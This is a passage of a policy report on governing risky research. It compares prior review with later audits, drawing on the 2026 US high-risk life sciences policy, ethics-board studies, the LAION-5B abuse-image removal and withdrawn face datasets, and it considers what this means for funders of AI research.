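The government gave itself until 18 October 2026 (90 days) to set up the review body and until 17 November (120 days) to issue guidance to universities. By early December it did not appear to have announced either. Harvard Medical School, whose list had entries up to 16 November, still placed the policy among future changes and advised institutions to watch for guidance. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a news item still online in early December, promised guidance within 120 days, a deadline that had already passed.

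One part of the policy gives agencies 180 days to issue guidance, which would be until 16 January 2027. Universities must have their committees in place by the same date, so some may have to appoint members before they know which standards those members will apply.

Meanwhile, work that NIH has flagged as potentially dangerous will stay paused until both the guidance and the review body exist, according to its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). A project that NIH paused in May 2025 had therefore waited about 19 months by December 2026, more than six times as long as the review is supposed to take.

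An AI funder that copied the design could avoid this by appointing its reviewers before it began requiring review. It could also let projects start automatically if the reviewers missed their deadline, but then the riskiest projects would start without a completed review whenever the reviewers fell behind.

### What critics of the 2026 policy say

Scientists most often complain that the policy's categories are unclear. ASM (2026), the American microbiologists' society, supports strong oversight but called the difference between dangerous and potentially dangerous research "ambiguous as written". The difference matters to laboratories because the government bans dangerous research but may fund potentially dangerous research. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the health department's summary, describes the policy as replacing several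 complex and subjective rules with "a single, clear standard". One policy is easier to find than three or four, but its text does not say how large a risk is "substantial". The review body will probably have to settle that case by case.

Even supporters of tighter control are unsure how the policy will work. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Reardon (2026) quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has argued for stricter rules, saying the outcome could range "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the government meant to chill all research connected with infectious diseases. NIH's director, Bhattacharya (2026), writes in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* that the policy is meant to prevent the most dangerous research while NIH continues to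 fund science that protects public health. Nobody can measure a chilling effect until the rules are in force, and even then the long pause will make it hard to tell the effect of the rules from the effect of the delay.

Others object to the ban itself. Shahbaz Salehi, who directs infection control at a Californian hospital, told Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) that hospitals need such studies to prepare for threats. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, ASM's strategy chief, Allen Segal, argued for spending on safer facilities and training instead. The health department had already said, when it welcomed the policy, that it would keep supporting research that develops vaccines and treatments. These objections are less relevant to AI, since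 a funder could adopt the attestations, reviews and audits without banning anything.

Infection Control Today also quotes Brenna Doran, a consultant, who asked what gap another committee would fill and "who chooses who sits at the table". The policy partly answers the second question by requiring the review body to provide its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, but it does not specify whether the names will be public. The agencies that fund the research will set up the body, although it is called an "independent third-party" body. A shared body is at least less exposed to one agency's interest in protecting its own grants. Reason (2025) reported that biosafety advocates would prefer public oversight outside the department that funds the research, but only Congress can create such oversight.

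Congress would also have to act before the government could stop dangerous research that uses private money. For now, universities that receive federal life-science funds must report such research once a year, and the government only encourages laboratories without federal money to adopt similar checks. An American funder that put the same tiers on AI grants would face the same limit, because a company that paid for its own processors would have no grant agreement to sign.

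## Can reviewers foresee harm from a proposal?

Supporters of prior review and of later audit disagree about whether anyone can tell from a plan which projects will do harm. Ethics boards, European grant experts and American dual-use reviewers have been making such judgements for years. Their record suggests they are good at raising issues applicants leave out, but much less reliable at deciding which projects to refuse. Nobody appears to have measured how much harm these reviews have prevented.

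### Two kinds of mistake

A reviewer can err by passing a harmful project or stopping a harmless one. Sensitivity is the share of harmful projects that reviewers catch, and specificity is the share of harmless projects that they pass. A reviewer who stopped every project would have perfect sensitivity but zero specificity, so sensitivity alone doesn't show whether review is useful.

Specificity matters a great deal when harmful projects are rare. Suppose 10 projects in 1,000 would do serious damage, and reviewers stop 80% of the harmful projects (their sensitivity) and clear 90% of the harmless ones (their specificity). They would stop eight of the ten harmful projects, but also 99 of the 990 harmless ones. Only about one in 13 of the projects they stopped would have done serious damage.

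The harm from a false alarm depends on what the reviewer does next. Refusing the forum team's grant could end the project, whereas asking the team to test its model on another dialect might add a week of work. A funder can therefore accept frequent false alarms from reviewers who ask questions and set conditions, but not from reviewers who refuse projects.

Neither figure is easy to measure, because nobody can observe what a stopped project would have done. If a panel persuades the forum team to keep its posts private, nobody will learn how many of their authors would have been traced by strangers. Researchers have instead compared experts' concerns with those of applicants, sent the same study to several boards, and submitted a fake study to see which boards approved it.

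### What European experts added to applicants' lists

The largest comparison comes from Horizon 2020, the EU research programme that preceded Horizon Europe. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020 grant proposals* (Buljan, Pina and Marušić, 2021) covers individual fellowships, doctoral training networks and grants from the European Research Council (ERC). Applicants filled in a checklist of ethics issues, and outside experts then screened proposals that were in line for funding.

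The sample covered 8,482 such proposals from 2016 to 2019. About 42% raised no ethics issues or had already dealt with them adequately. Experts attached conditions to the other 4,936. In those proposals, applicants had declared 8,002 issues and the experts identified 18,283. The gap was widest in the physical sciences and engineering (including information science), where experts found 4,576 issues and applicants 1,367. Applicants did not improve over the four years, and those from countries with strong research records did no better than the rest.

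So experts can find issues, as Stanford's panel did, that applicants leave out of a proposal. But the ratio exaggerates the gap for applicants as a whole, because Buljan and colleagues excluded the proposals that experts had cleared. It also counts a missing permit the same as a serious danger. The largest differences were in work with non-EU countries and in environment, health and safety. The researchers describe these issues as more legal in nature because they require particular documents.

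Applicants recognised familiar issues, such as research on people and personal data, better than possible military use or misuse. The forum team would probably have declared its use of personal data. But the checklist had no heading for AI, and its misuse heading covered purposes such as terrorism. An insurer's use of the model would have belonged under "other", and might not have occurred to anyone.

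The comparison also matters for tiered review, which often relies on researchers to declare their own risks. The number of issues applicants declared was the best single predictor of the number experts found, but it explained only 19% of the variation. A funder that sent reviewers only the projects whose applicants had declared several problems would miss many other projects with problems.

Buljan and colleagues treated the experts' lists of issues as the correct answers and measured how far applicants fell short of them. They had no information about what happened later, so they could not test the experts' predictions by checking whether the listed issues became problems or whether projects with short lists did damage.

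### One study, many committees

If committees could reliably judge a study from its plan, they would usually reach the same verdict on the same plan. Several exercises have tested whether English ethics committees do.

Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016), in *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, sent the same plan to 12 committees without telling their members that others were reading it. The trial would compare stopping premature babies' milk feeds during a blood transfusion with continuing them, both already common practices in hospitals. Babies would take part unless their parents objected. Nine committees approved the plan after discussion, and three refused because they considered this form of consent invalid.

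Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, compared that exercise with two others run by England's Health Research Authority, in which committees could not question the researchers. They listed the themes each committee discussed and scored its consistency as the share of those themes that more than half the committees had raised. A committee that raised only such themes would score 1.

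| Study that committees reviewed | Committees | Decisions | Average consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk feeds during transfusions for premature babies | 12 | 9 approved, 3 refused | 0.32 |
| Chinese herbal medicine for urinary infections | 15 | 9 asked for changes, 6 refused | 0.23 |
| Sleeping boxes for newborns who share their parents' bed | 20 | 15 asked for changes, 5 refused | 0.35 |

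Only one committee in the three exercises scored above 0.5. But a low score may partly reflect thoroughness, since a committee's score falls whenever it notices something the others missed. Many of the points that only some committees raised were also minor. In the herbal medicine exercise, 37 of the 130 themes concerned the information sheet for patients.

Committees agreed more about obvious physical dangers. In the study of sleeping boxes, 19 of the 20 committees commented on how parents would use the box. Of the 15 committees that read the herbal medicine plan, 10 asked about worsening infections or side effects.

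The verdicts are more worrying than the scores. If the transfusion trial was acceptable, a quarter of the committees wrongly refused it, and if it was not, three quarters wrongly approved it. But the three that refused it disagreed with the others on a question of principle, whether parents who say nothing have consented, and better forecasts of the babies' health would not have settled that.

Gale and colleagues deliberately tested a contentious form of consent, and only 27 of the 88 committees they invited agreed to take part, so their result does not show how often committees disagree about ordinary studies. Still, it shows that one committee's refusal is weak evidence that a project is unacceptable, which matters if that committee controls a national grant or a public supercomputer.

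### What boards miss

A more direct test of sensitivity is to give reviewers a project they ought to stop. Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) did this in an undercover operation that Kutz (2009) described to Congress in *Human Subjects Research*. They invented a company, a researcher and a device for healing women after surgery, and made the device match examples of "significant risk" devices in government guidance. They sent the plan to three commercial ethics boards that asked for relatively little paperwork.

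One board approved the plan unanimously and recorded in its minutes that the study was "probably very safe". The other two boards asked questions too detailed for the investigators to answer. A member of one of these two boards called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

The observed sensitivity was two in three, but with a sample of three the true figure could lie anywhere between 9% and 99%. The first board's failure is more informative. The fictitious company claimed that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already cleared the device, and the board did not search the FDA's public database, which had no record of it. AI reviewers could make the same mistake by accepting the forum team's word that its data are anonymous without checking.

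Boards may also spend their time on matters other than harm. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* describes a study by Lidz and colleagues of 104 reviews by panels at 10 large medical institutions. The panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of cases. Yet when a study carried more than minimal risk, 21% of reviews did not discuss ways to reduce that risk. Some study plans may already have addressed this, but a panel is unlikely to foresee much about a danger it does not discuss.

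### Whether ethics boards prevent harm

None of these studies measures how much harm review prevents, and reviews of the literature have found few studies that could. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) covers 198 studies published up to 2014, none of them a controlled trial of ethics review. About three quarters examined administrative processes, and only seven studied research participants.

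According to Nicholls and colleagues, a systematic review by Abbott and Grady (2011) had already concluded that evidence on the risks participants actually experience would help, and that people needed a clearer idea of what ethics boards should achieve.

GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) found that the two American agencies responsible for the boards check whether boards follow the rules but have never assessed how well boards protect people. This is partly because researchers have no validated measure of protection, and partly because boards share the work with universities, sponsors and researchers, which makes a board's own contribution hard to isolate. When agencies revised the Common Rule, they considered a national database of injuries and other adverse events, which might have let them compare boards. They dropped the idea after many commenters doubted that such varied data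 would support general conclusions.

GAO recommended that the agencies find ways to measure the boards' effectiveness, such as using mock research plans to test whether boards notice the main ethical problems. The agencies consulted experts, most recently at a public meeting in October 2024, but the health department (HHS) adopted no new measure. GAO still closed the recommendation because the consultation met the recommendation's intent. *Human Research Protections during Emergencies*, a newer review of rapid ethics checks during disasters and epidemics, describes the empirical research as limited and its methods as inconsistent.

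Ethics boards may prevent much harm despite the lack of evidence that they do. A board could have led many researchers to abandon dangerous studies before applying, and no dataset would record it. But supporters of prior review cannot cite the boards as proof that it works. Even good evidence about boards would cover only harm to research participants, which is easier to foresee than what an insurer might do with a published model.

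### The record of dual-use review before 2026

Dual-use reviewers have to consider harm to the public as well as to participants, so their task is closer to an AI funder's. Before the 2026 policy, the strictest American check was an HHS review of projects expected to create, transfer or use "enhanced" pathogens, which scientists have made more dangerous and which could cause a pandemic.

ASPR's *Research Reviews* lists only four projects that went through this process:

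- Two were bird-flu projects that NIH had funded in 2013 and that fell under a government pause in 2014. In 2018 NIH referred them for review, and the reviewers found both acceptable with changes to increase the benefits and reduce the risks. They also concluded that no safer method could answer the same questions equally well.
- The third, a group of influenza research centres referred in 2019, received money only for its work without enhanced pathogens.
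- The fourth, referred in 2024, received no money at all. HHS does not publish proposals that it did not fund.

The reviewers therefore changed or refused every project they saw. This could mean that the review was careful or that NIH referred only the clearest cases. To tell which, an outsider would need to know what NIH chose not to refer.

NIH officials told GAO that each year from late 2017 to mid-2024 the agency supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects with germs and toxins covered by the wider dual-use rules. These rules covered different research, and most of those projects would have had no reason to go to HHS. Still, judging by these figures, much depended on the staff who decided what to refer.

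Those staff had to decide whether a project was "reasonably anticipated" to involve an enhanced pathogen. The Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research* reports that in 2023 GAO asked HHS to set a standard for this phrase so that staff would apply it consistently. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) warned that gaps in the policy might let some of this research escape oversight. HHS had not carried out GAO's recommendations by December 2025.

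The government's biosecurity advisers said in a draft report that the rules' definition of covered pathogens put too much emphasis on those that were both highly transmissible and highly virulent, according to the Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*. Reviewers might therefore overlook research on a virus like the one that causes COVID-19, which the advisers wanted the rules to cover.

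These criticisms concern what the government told people to look for, and they do not show how well reviewers judged the projects. The public record has little evidence on that. The Congressional Research Service found no published figures on how many researchers withdrew a project after NIH referred it. HHS agencies report the results of wider dual-use reviews to the White House but not to the public. It is also impossible to count the dangerous projects that reviewers approved. None of the sources that GAO examined identified an outbreak that definitively came from this kind of research, although some raised the possibility that a laboratory accident caused the COVID-19 pandemic.

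Some of these projects were also unusually easy to recognise as risky. One was titled "Mimicking evolution to define mechanisms of airborne transmission of H7N9 viruses", so a reviewer could see the danger from the title alone. Unexpected results are harder to foresee. In 2001 scientists trying to make a contraceptive vaccine for mice produced a strain of mousepox that could defeat vaccination. GAO reports concern that terrorists might apply the same techniques to smallpox.

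Federal law (42 U.S.C. § 6627) requires the government to identify and review federally funded work that fell outside the policy but unexpectedly produced results involving enhanced pathogens. The forum project is more like the mousepox experiment than the bird-flu studies, because its stated purpose is to help people and the danger comes from a by-product.

### Impact statements at computing conferences

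Authors who submit a paper to a conference have finished the research, so they should find it easier than grant applicants to describe what could go wrong. The AI conference NeurIPS tested this on a large scale in 2020, when it required a broader impact statement in every paper. It replaced the statement with a checklist the following year.

*Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* reports that researchers avoided critical discussion of harm in such statements. This is poor evidence about whether they could foresee harm, because they may have seen dangers and left them out. A funder would have the same problem with any statement that affects an applicant's chances, though less so if, like Stanford, it judged academic merit first.

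Conferences have since asked authors for more specific information and brought in other readers. In its 2023 code of ethics, NeurIPS told authors whose work involved human participants to go through their institution's ethics process, or an informal equivalent if it had none. USENIX Security required an ethics section in every paper submitted for 2025, and its organisers wanted authors to consider harm during the research, on publication and in the future.

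Cranor and colleagues recommend that peer reviewers flag doubtful papers to a separate, multidisciplinary ethics committee. They also suggest that conferences publish how many papers went through ethics review and, in broad terms, what happened to them. These figures would measure how often reviewers raise concerns. To learn whether reviewers flagged the right papers, someone would have to check years later how people had used both the flagged papers and the others.

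Disclosing a product flaw under security conferences' rules takes much less foresight than reviewing a proposal, because the flaw already exists and the researchers know which product has it. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, for example, expects researchers to tell the maker and other affected parties about a flaw, ideally 45 to 90 days before publication.

### Foresight at the three gates

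Reviewers should be able to foresee harm better as a project becomes more concrete, but the evidence is indirect because none of these studies followed the same projects from grant to compute request to dataset release.

Reviewers of grant applications seem better at raising questions than at giving verdicts. Experts in Horizon 2020 more than doubled the applicants' lists of issues, while English committees disagreed over whether to approve the same study. These findings favour grant reviews that set conditions and refuse a project only when the danger is part of its stated aim, as with some of the bird-flu work. The low consistency scores also suggest that a second independent reader would add many new points, though some would be trivial.

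Horizon 2020 experts often set requirements that researchers could meet after signing the grant agreement. For the fellowships and training networks, more than 99% of requirements fell due after signature, typically in the third month for fellowships and the twelfth for networks. For ERC grants, only 26% did, so much of the difference probably comes from how each scheme organises its work rather than from researchers being unable to answer sooner.

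Researchers often request computing time around when those answers would be due. By then the forum team could name its forums, say how many posts it had in each dialect and explain how it planned to hide usernames. A reviewer could compare these details with the conditions on the grant. None of the studies tested whether reviewers would foresee more harm at this stage, and the American and British compute programmes record too little about harm to answer the question.

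The argument that later review allows better judgement is strongest when a team is ready to release a dataset or model, because a reviewer can then test it, as CommonPool's auditors did after its release. A grant reviewer could only guess how many forum posts would be traceable to their writers through a search engine.

This improvement applies mainly to faults in the dataset or model, because predicting how other people will use it remains difficult. A reviewer with the finished forum model can measure its errors in each dialect but still has to guess whether an insurer will want it. More concrete plans therefore help much more with privacy and bias than with misuse, so reviewers might as well ask about misuse early, while the team can still choose to build something else.

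A public funder could test this with the mock plans that GAO suggested. It could collect old projects whose datasets auditors have since examined, choose 60 that had serious faults and 60 that did not, and remove the names. One panel would read the original proposals, another would read the compute requests, and a third would inspect the datasets. If reviewers were right about 80% of the time, the funder could use samples of this size to estimate each panel's sensitivity and specificity to within about 10 percentage points. It would have to leave out famous cases, because reviewers who recognised a project would already know what had gone wrong.

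## Can harm be undone once a dataset or model is out?

Reviewers can judge a finished dataset better than a plan, but by then a mistake may be hard to repair. Reversibility is the share of a harm that people can still avert if they find a problem after release. Later audits are enough when reversibility is high, but when it is close to zero, only a check before release can prevent the harm.

Whether harm can be undone depends on how many copies exist and how many it takes to do harm. Suppose 1,000 people have downloaded the forum posts when an auditor finds that strangers can trace the authors. The team asks everyone to delete the files, and each person has a 99% chance of doing so. The chance that no copy survives is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about one in 23,000. With ten holders, it would be about 90%.

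One surviving copy of a dataset is enough for a privacy breach, but harm from ordinary use shrinks much faster as people stop using a dataset or model. If 990 of 1,000 laboratories stop using a biased model, about 99% of the harm stops too.

### LAION-5B, from release to repair

LAION-5B is a list of 5.85 billion links to images on the public web, each with a caption. LAION, a non-profit research organisation, released it in 2022 so that researchers outside a few large companies could train models on images and text. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how volunteers started from about 50 billion images in a public archive of the web and used an existing AI model to keep those that matched their captions. They used AI filters to remove illegal images, but left in pornographic and violent ones, with labels, so that safety researchers could study them. They recommended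 the dataset for academic research only.

Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe's earlier audit, *Multimodal datasets* (2021), had reported misogyny, pornography and harmful stereotypes in LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor. LAION responded by improving its labels for the larger release. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*, public chats show that LAION's leaders had known since 2021 that their datasets might include images of child sexual abuse.

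In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory showed that LAION-5B included child sexual abuse images. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) compared digital fingerprints of the dataset's images, called hashes, with those of known abuse images. The study also used classifiers and searched for similar pictures. The researchers did not look at the material themselves, and a Canadian child-protection centre confirmed matches where it could. They found 3,226 suspected images and obtained outside confirmation for 1,008.

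That is about one confirmed image in 5.8 million, but Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset would have some of the images unless they had taken "extraordinary measures". *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) warns that just downloading some datasets can create legal liability, and LAION-5B is an obvious example.

LAION (2023) took its datasets offline on 19 December, the day it learned of the report. It later complained that Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months without telling it, and that it had heard from journalists instead. If so, the images stayed available longer than necessary. Auditors of public projects could avoid such a delay by telling the host first.

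The repair took a little over eight months. LAION (2024) compared its list with 16.2 million hashes from child-protection organisations and further hashes from Thiel, and removed 2,236 links. It also removed links to images that might reveal private information about children. On 30 August 2024 it released the cleaned list, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion entries. People with an old copy can delete whatever is missing from the new list. Because the new list also leaves out tens of millions of other entries, comparing the two does not show which links led to abuse images.

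LAION describes 2,236 as an upper limit on the links to known abuse images, because more than half of them were probably dead by then. Dead links reduce the risk to new users, but somebody who downloaded the images in 2022 may have copies from links that died later. The hashes also cover only images that child-protection organisations already knew about, although LAION removed more entries that its own filters flagged as suspicious.

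Because LAION distributed links, an image deleted from its original website became unavailable to later downloaders. But nobody controlled the copies already downloaded. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that an open dataset is hard to clean, or stop distributing, when no central body hosts the data. LAION could fix its own list, but it had to rely on everyone with an old copy to fix theirs.

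### Public computers and the LAION models

Researchers had trained models on LAION data with public supercomputing well before the withdrawal. Schuhmann and colleagues reproduced CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, on JUWELS Booster, a supercomputer at the Jülich research centre in Germany. They trained their models on 128 to 400 graphics processors. The Gauss Centre for Supercomputing, which awards time on Germany's national machines, funded the computing time.

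Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) went further in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, training on up to two billion image-text pairs with as many as 1,520 processors and publishing all their models. They did most of the training at Jülich and some on a cluster belonging to the company Stability AI. European machines have supported similar work since. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) acknowledges computing time on JUWELS Booster and on LEONARDO, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Italy, though its acknowledgements do not show whether it used LAION data.

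LAION's documentation lists two ethics checks on the dataset. The human-subjects office at the University of Washington, a public university, said the work did not need board review because the data were public and the researchers did not interact with the people pictured. Ethics reviewers for the NeurIPS conference found no serious issues. The documentation does not mention a test of the images in either check, and the rules gave the Washington office little reason to ask for one.

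The two papers on the Jülich models mention no ethics review by the Gauss Centre or the computing centre. Under LRZ's 2026 call *GCS large scale project on SuperMUC-NG*, reviewers judge applications to use another Gauss machine "only according to their scientific excellence and technical feasibility". That call is later and covers a different computer, so it does not prove what reviewers asked the LAION researchers, but it makes an ethics review at the application stage seem unlikely. LAION did discuss the abuse images with Hamburg's data protection commissioner, but mentioned this only when it announced the withdrawal.

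An upfront check could have worked here without much foresight. The operator of a public supercomputer could require users to check large image collections against child-protection hash lists before loading them. Stanford recommended such checks for future datasets, and LAION concluded that the best current filters were not reliable enough on their own. The rule would also protect the operator, since users might otherwise unknowingly store illegal images on its disks. The rule would miss new images that are not on any list, and it would not bind companies with their own computers.

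### Withdrawn datasets that stayed in use

LAION's withdrawal was unusually thorough. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, studied what happened after quieter ones. They examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited three collections used in face and person recognition. The owners of two of these had withdrawn them in April 2019:

- MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of face images from Microsoft
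- DukeMTMC, a set of videos of people on Duke University's campus

MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC remained popular after their withdrawal in 2019. In a sample of about a fifth of the papers citing each dataset or versions made from it, Peng and colleagues counted 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC in papers published in 2020. Scaled up, that is roughly 270 and 370 uses. The true totals are probably higher, because the researchers could not find every version.

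Most of the continued use came through derived datasets, in which other researchers had cropped, cleaned or relabelled the original. *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, an earlier count by Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, found 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data after its removal, at least 116 of them through derived datasets. The original videos had disappeared, but two derived collections with images from them were still online. The full original of MS-Celeb-1M was still available from two file-sharing sites, five derived datasets included its images, and 20 software repositories offered models trained on it.

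The owners had also not told people to stop using the data. Microsoft said it removed its dataset because "the research challenge is over". DukeMTMC's web page simply stopped working, though one of the dataset's creators apologised for breaking the ethics board's guidelines. The team had therefore gone through an ethics board before collecting any data, but the board's approval did not prevent the release. Peng and colleagues report that the team recorded outdoors and published the videos without protections, contrary to the guidelines.

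Withdrawing a dataset with a clear explanation might work better, but there is no agreed way to do this. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) reports that creators often remove a dataset without explaining why or telling people not to use it, and recommends a prominent notice where the files used to be. Use may also decline over time. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found four software projects using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with the 21 found earlier by Peng and colleagues. The two studies used different search methods, so the actual decline may be smaller.

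Corrections often fail to reach AI training data too. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) estimates that peS2o, a collection of scientific papers for training AI, includes about 12,200 of 38,422 retracted papers. In 79% of a checked sample, the collection did not mention the retraction.

Some faults in datasets go unnoticed for years. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which had helped confirm Thiel's findings, examined NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images for training software to detect nudity. It found nearly 680 images that it knew or suspected to be child sexual abuse material or otherwise harmful. NudeNet had been available to download since June 2019, and 404 Media's *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images* reports that more than 250 academic works had cited or used it.

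Birhane and colleagues argue that closing a dataset after an audit is often a step backwards, because it does little about the underlying faults and makes the data harder for other researchers to study. The NAIRR Task Force's proposed quarantine would have kept retired datasets available for study, but only those the programme hosted.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can run it without contacting the developer, so the developer cannot switch it off. A developer who regrets publishing weights can still do four things, each of which works for some users:

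- **Takedown.** The Stanford report advised developers to stop distributing image generators trained on LAION-5B where feasible. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports that the company Runway removed one, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from Hugging Face. That was about eight months after the report. Newcomers had to look elsewhere, but people who already had the file kept it.
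- **Licences.** The licence for MS-Celeb-1M allowed only non-commercial research, yet of the 21 repositories with models trained on it, only three passed on that restriction. Many developers assume that a dataset's licence does not apply to a model trained on it, and Peng and colleagues found software companies unwilling to give a definite answer.
- **Patches.** A developer can publish a safer version, which helps users who want one. Somebody who wants the old behaviour can keep the old file.
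- **Retraining.** Training again on cleaned data removes the fault from the next model, but costs about as much as the first attempt. The forum team would need another 50,000 GPU-hours, and the old model would still be in circulation.

Developers can try to prevent harm by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, but users can undo this. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that some leading developers have voluntarily excluded data on viruses when training biological models. If the data are still online, other people can download the finished model and train it further on the excluded data.

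Image generators continue to cause harm, though nobody can say how much comes from models trained on LAION-5B. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* records 491 reports containing realistic AI-generated abuse images in 2025, up from 193 in 2024. These figures do not show which models people used and depend on how many people report images, so they are weak evidence about whether Runway's takedown helped.

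Publishing also has benefits. Schuhmann and colleagues argue that when companies keep models and datasets private, outsiders cannot look for the causes of bad behaviour, and research is concentrated in the few institutions with access. Thiel could audit LAION-5B only because it was public. A private dataset of the same size might include the same images without anyone outside the company finding out.

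### Which harms a late audit can repair

The forum project could cause four kinds of harm that differ greatly in how much a funder can put right.

| Harm | Example | What people can still do | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy breach | A stranger traces a post to its author | Delete known copies and warn the authors | Very low |
| Misuse of a capability | An insurer screens applicants with the model | Penalise users who can be identified | Low, or moderate for known companies |
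| Biased benchmark | Other teams test their software on the faulty dataset | Publish a corrected version and reject papers that use the old one | Moderate, but slow |
| Wasted funds | The team's data turn out to be useless | Stop payments and reclaim money | High early in the grant, low at the end |

Funders can sometimes limit the harm from a privacy breach after release, since warning the people who wrote the posts would let some of them delete their accounts before anybody traced them. But once an employer has learned that someone wrote about depression, the funder cannot undo the disclosure. The people who keep copies after a withdrawal may also be the ones with the worst intentions, since careful users are the most likely to delete theirs.

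How well a government can stop misuse depends on who does it. A government could ban insurers from using such scores and fine those that did, because insurers have offices and keep records. It would have far less success against an anonymous user who ran the model at home.

A benchmark is a standard test that researchers use to compare systems, and a biased one does harm as long as people trust its results. Labeled Faces in the Wild, the third dataset that Peng and colleagues studied, appeared in 2007. In 2019 its creators added a warning that good results on it did not show a system was fit for commercial use, but Peng and colleagues still found four commercial systems that advertised their scores. Even a late correction is worth making, because each user who switches to a better test reduces the harm.

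Money is the simplest case because the loss cannot exceed what the funder has spent. If the forum team spends its $600,000 evenly over three years and an audit finds after the first year that the project is worthless, the funder can save $400,000 by stopping. An audit after the final payment would save nothing unless the funder could reclaim the grant.

Later audits are a reasonable way to protect money and scientific quality. A funder has much more to gain from a check before publication when the risk is to privacy or comes from capabilities that anonymous people could misuse.

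### Controlled access to people's genomes

A dataset can be published with limits on who can download it. NIH, for example, keeps individual people's genetic records in a database called dbGaP and gives them only to approved researchers.

1. The researcher applies, describing the study and the data it needs, and an official at the researcher's institution signs the application too.
2. A committee of NIH staff checks whether the study fits what the people in the dataset agreed to when they gave their data.
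3. The researcher and the institution accept terms. They must keep the data secure, may not try to identify anybody and may not pass the data on.
4. NIH reviews the project each year and can suspend or end access if somebody breaks the terms.

Users still have copies, and NIH cannot guarantee that they will all delete them. But it has a list of everyone who should have the data and can penalise those who misuse it. Under the deletion probabilities above, repair is likely with ten known holders and very unlikely with 1,000 unknown ones.

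Even light access controls provide such a list. Users of Re-LAION-5B must state their affiliation and agree to conditions before downloading it, whereas neither DukeMTMC nor Labeled Faces in the Wild required users to give any information. The forum team could register its users too, or add a committee that refused applicants without a research purpose. The team would also have to require the same terms for any model trained on the posts, because the DukeMTMC data spread through derived copies.

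Such a gate requires staff and makes researchers wait, and it may conflict with a funder's requirement that results be open, like that of the NAIRR pilot. US policy on data storage leaves some room for both openness and controlled access. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (National Academies, 2025) reports that, under federal guidance, research databases should be open in a way consistent with privacy and the protection of sensitive data, and their security should match how sensitive the data are.

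### Tiers for biological data

Controls on genomic data protect the people the data come from, but some biosecurity researchers now want to restrict data because of what AI could learn from them. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, modelled on laboratory safety levels. The level depends on how much the data could help a model acquire dangerous abilities, and each level adds restrictions to those of the level below. According to an earlier abstract with the same title, more than 100 researchers at an anniversary meeting of the Asilomar conference endorsed controls on data to prevent uses such as bioweapons development.

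*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026) asks governments and research funders to restrict only a narrow set of data on pathogens, leaving most data open, and to reassess the restrictions regularly. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes a parallel system for AI programs, with risk levels for the programs and checks on who uses them. It adds that controlled access lets a provider oversee what people do with a program after they get it, so the same controls would also make later audits easier.

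Supporters deny that access controls must hold science back. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) describes American biological data as scattered among separate systems that do not work together, and presents managed access as part of a plan to join them up. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the data-level proposal, told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access but that nobody should post such data where "no one can track who downloads it".

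Like the withdrawal of the face datasets, the proposals cannot retrieve what is already public. They would work best for experiments with unpublished results. Pannu also said that no expert-backed guidance yet existed on which data are dangerous, so a funder that introduced the tiers now would have to decide that for itself.

No one has shown how long restrictions on biological data would delay dangerous AI capabilities. BlueDot Impact's *Build biological data access controls* supports the restrictions and argues that they could cause a delay, but says that "nobody is doing the empirical work" to confirm it. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model, one with the restricted data and one without, and measuring how much public data and computing time the second needed to catch up.

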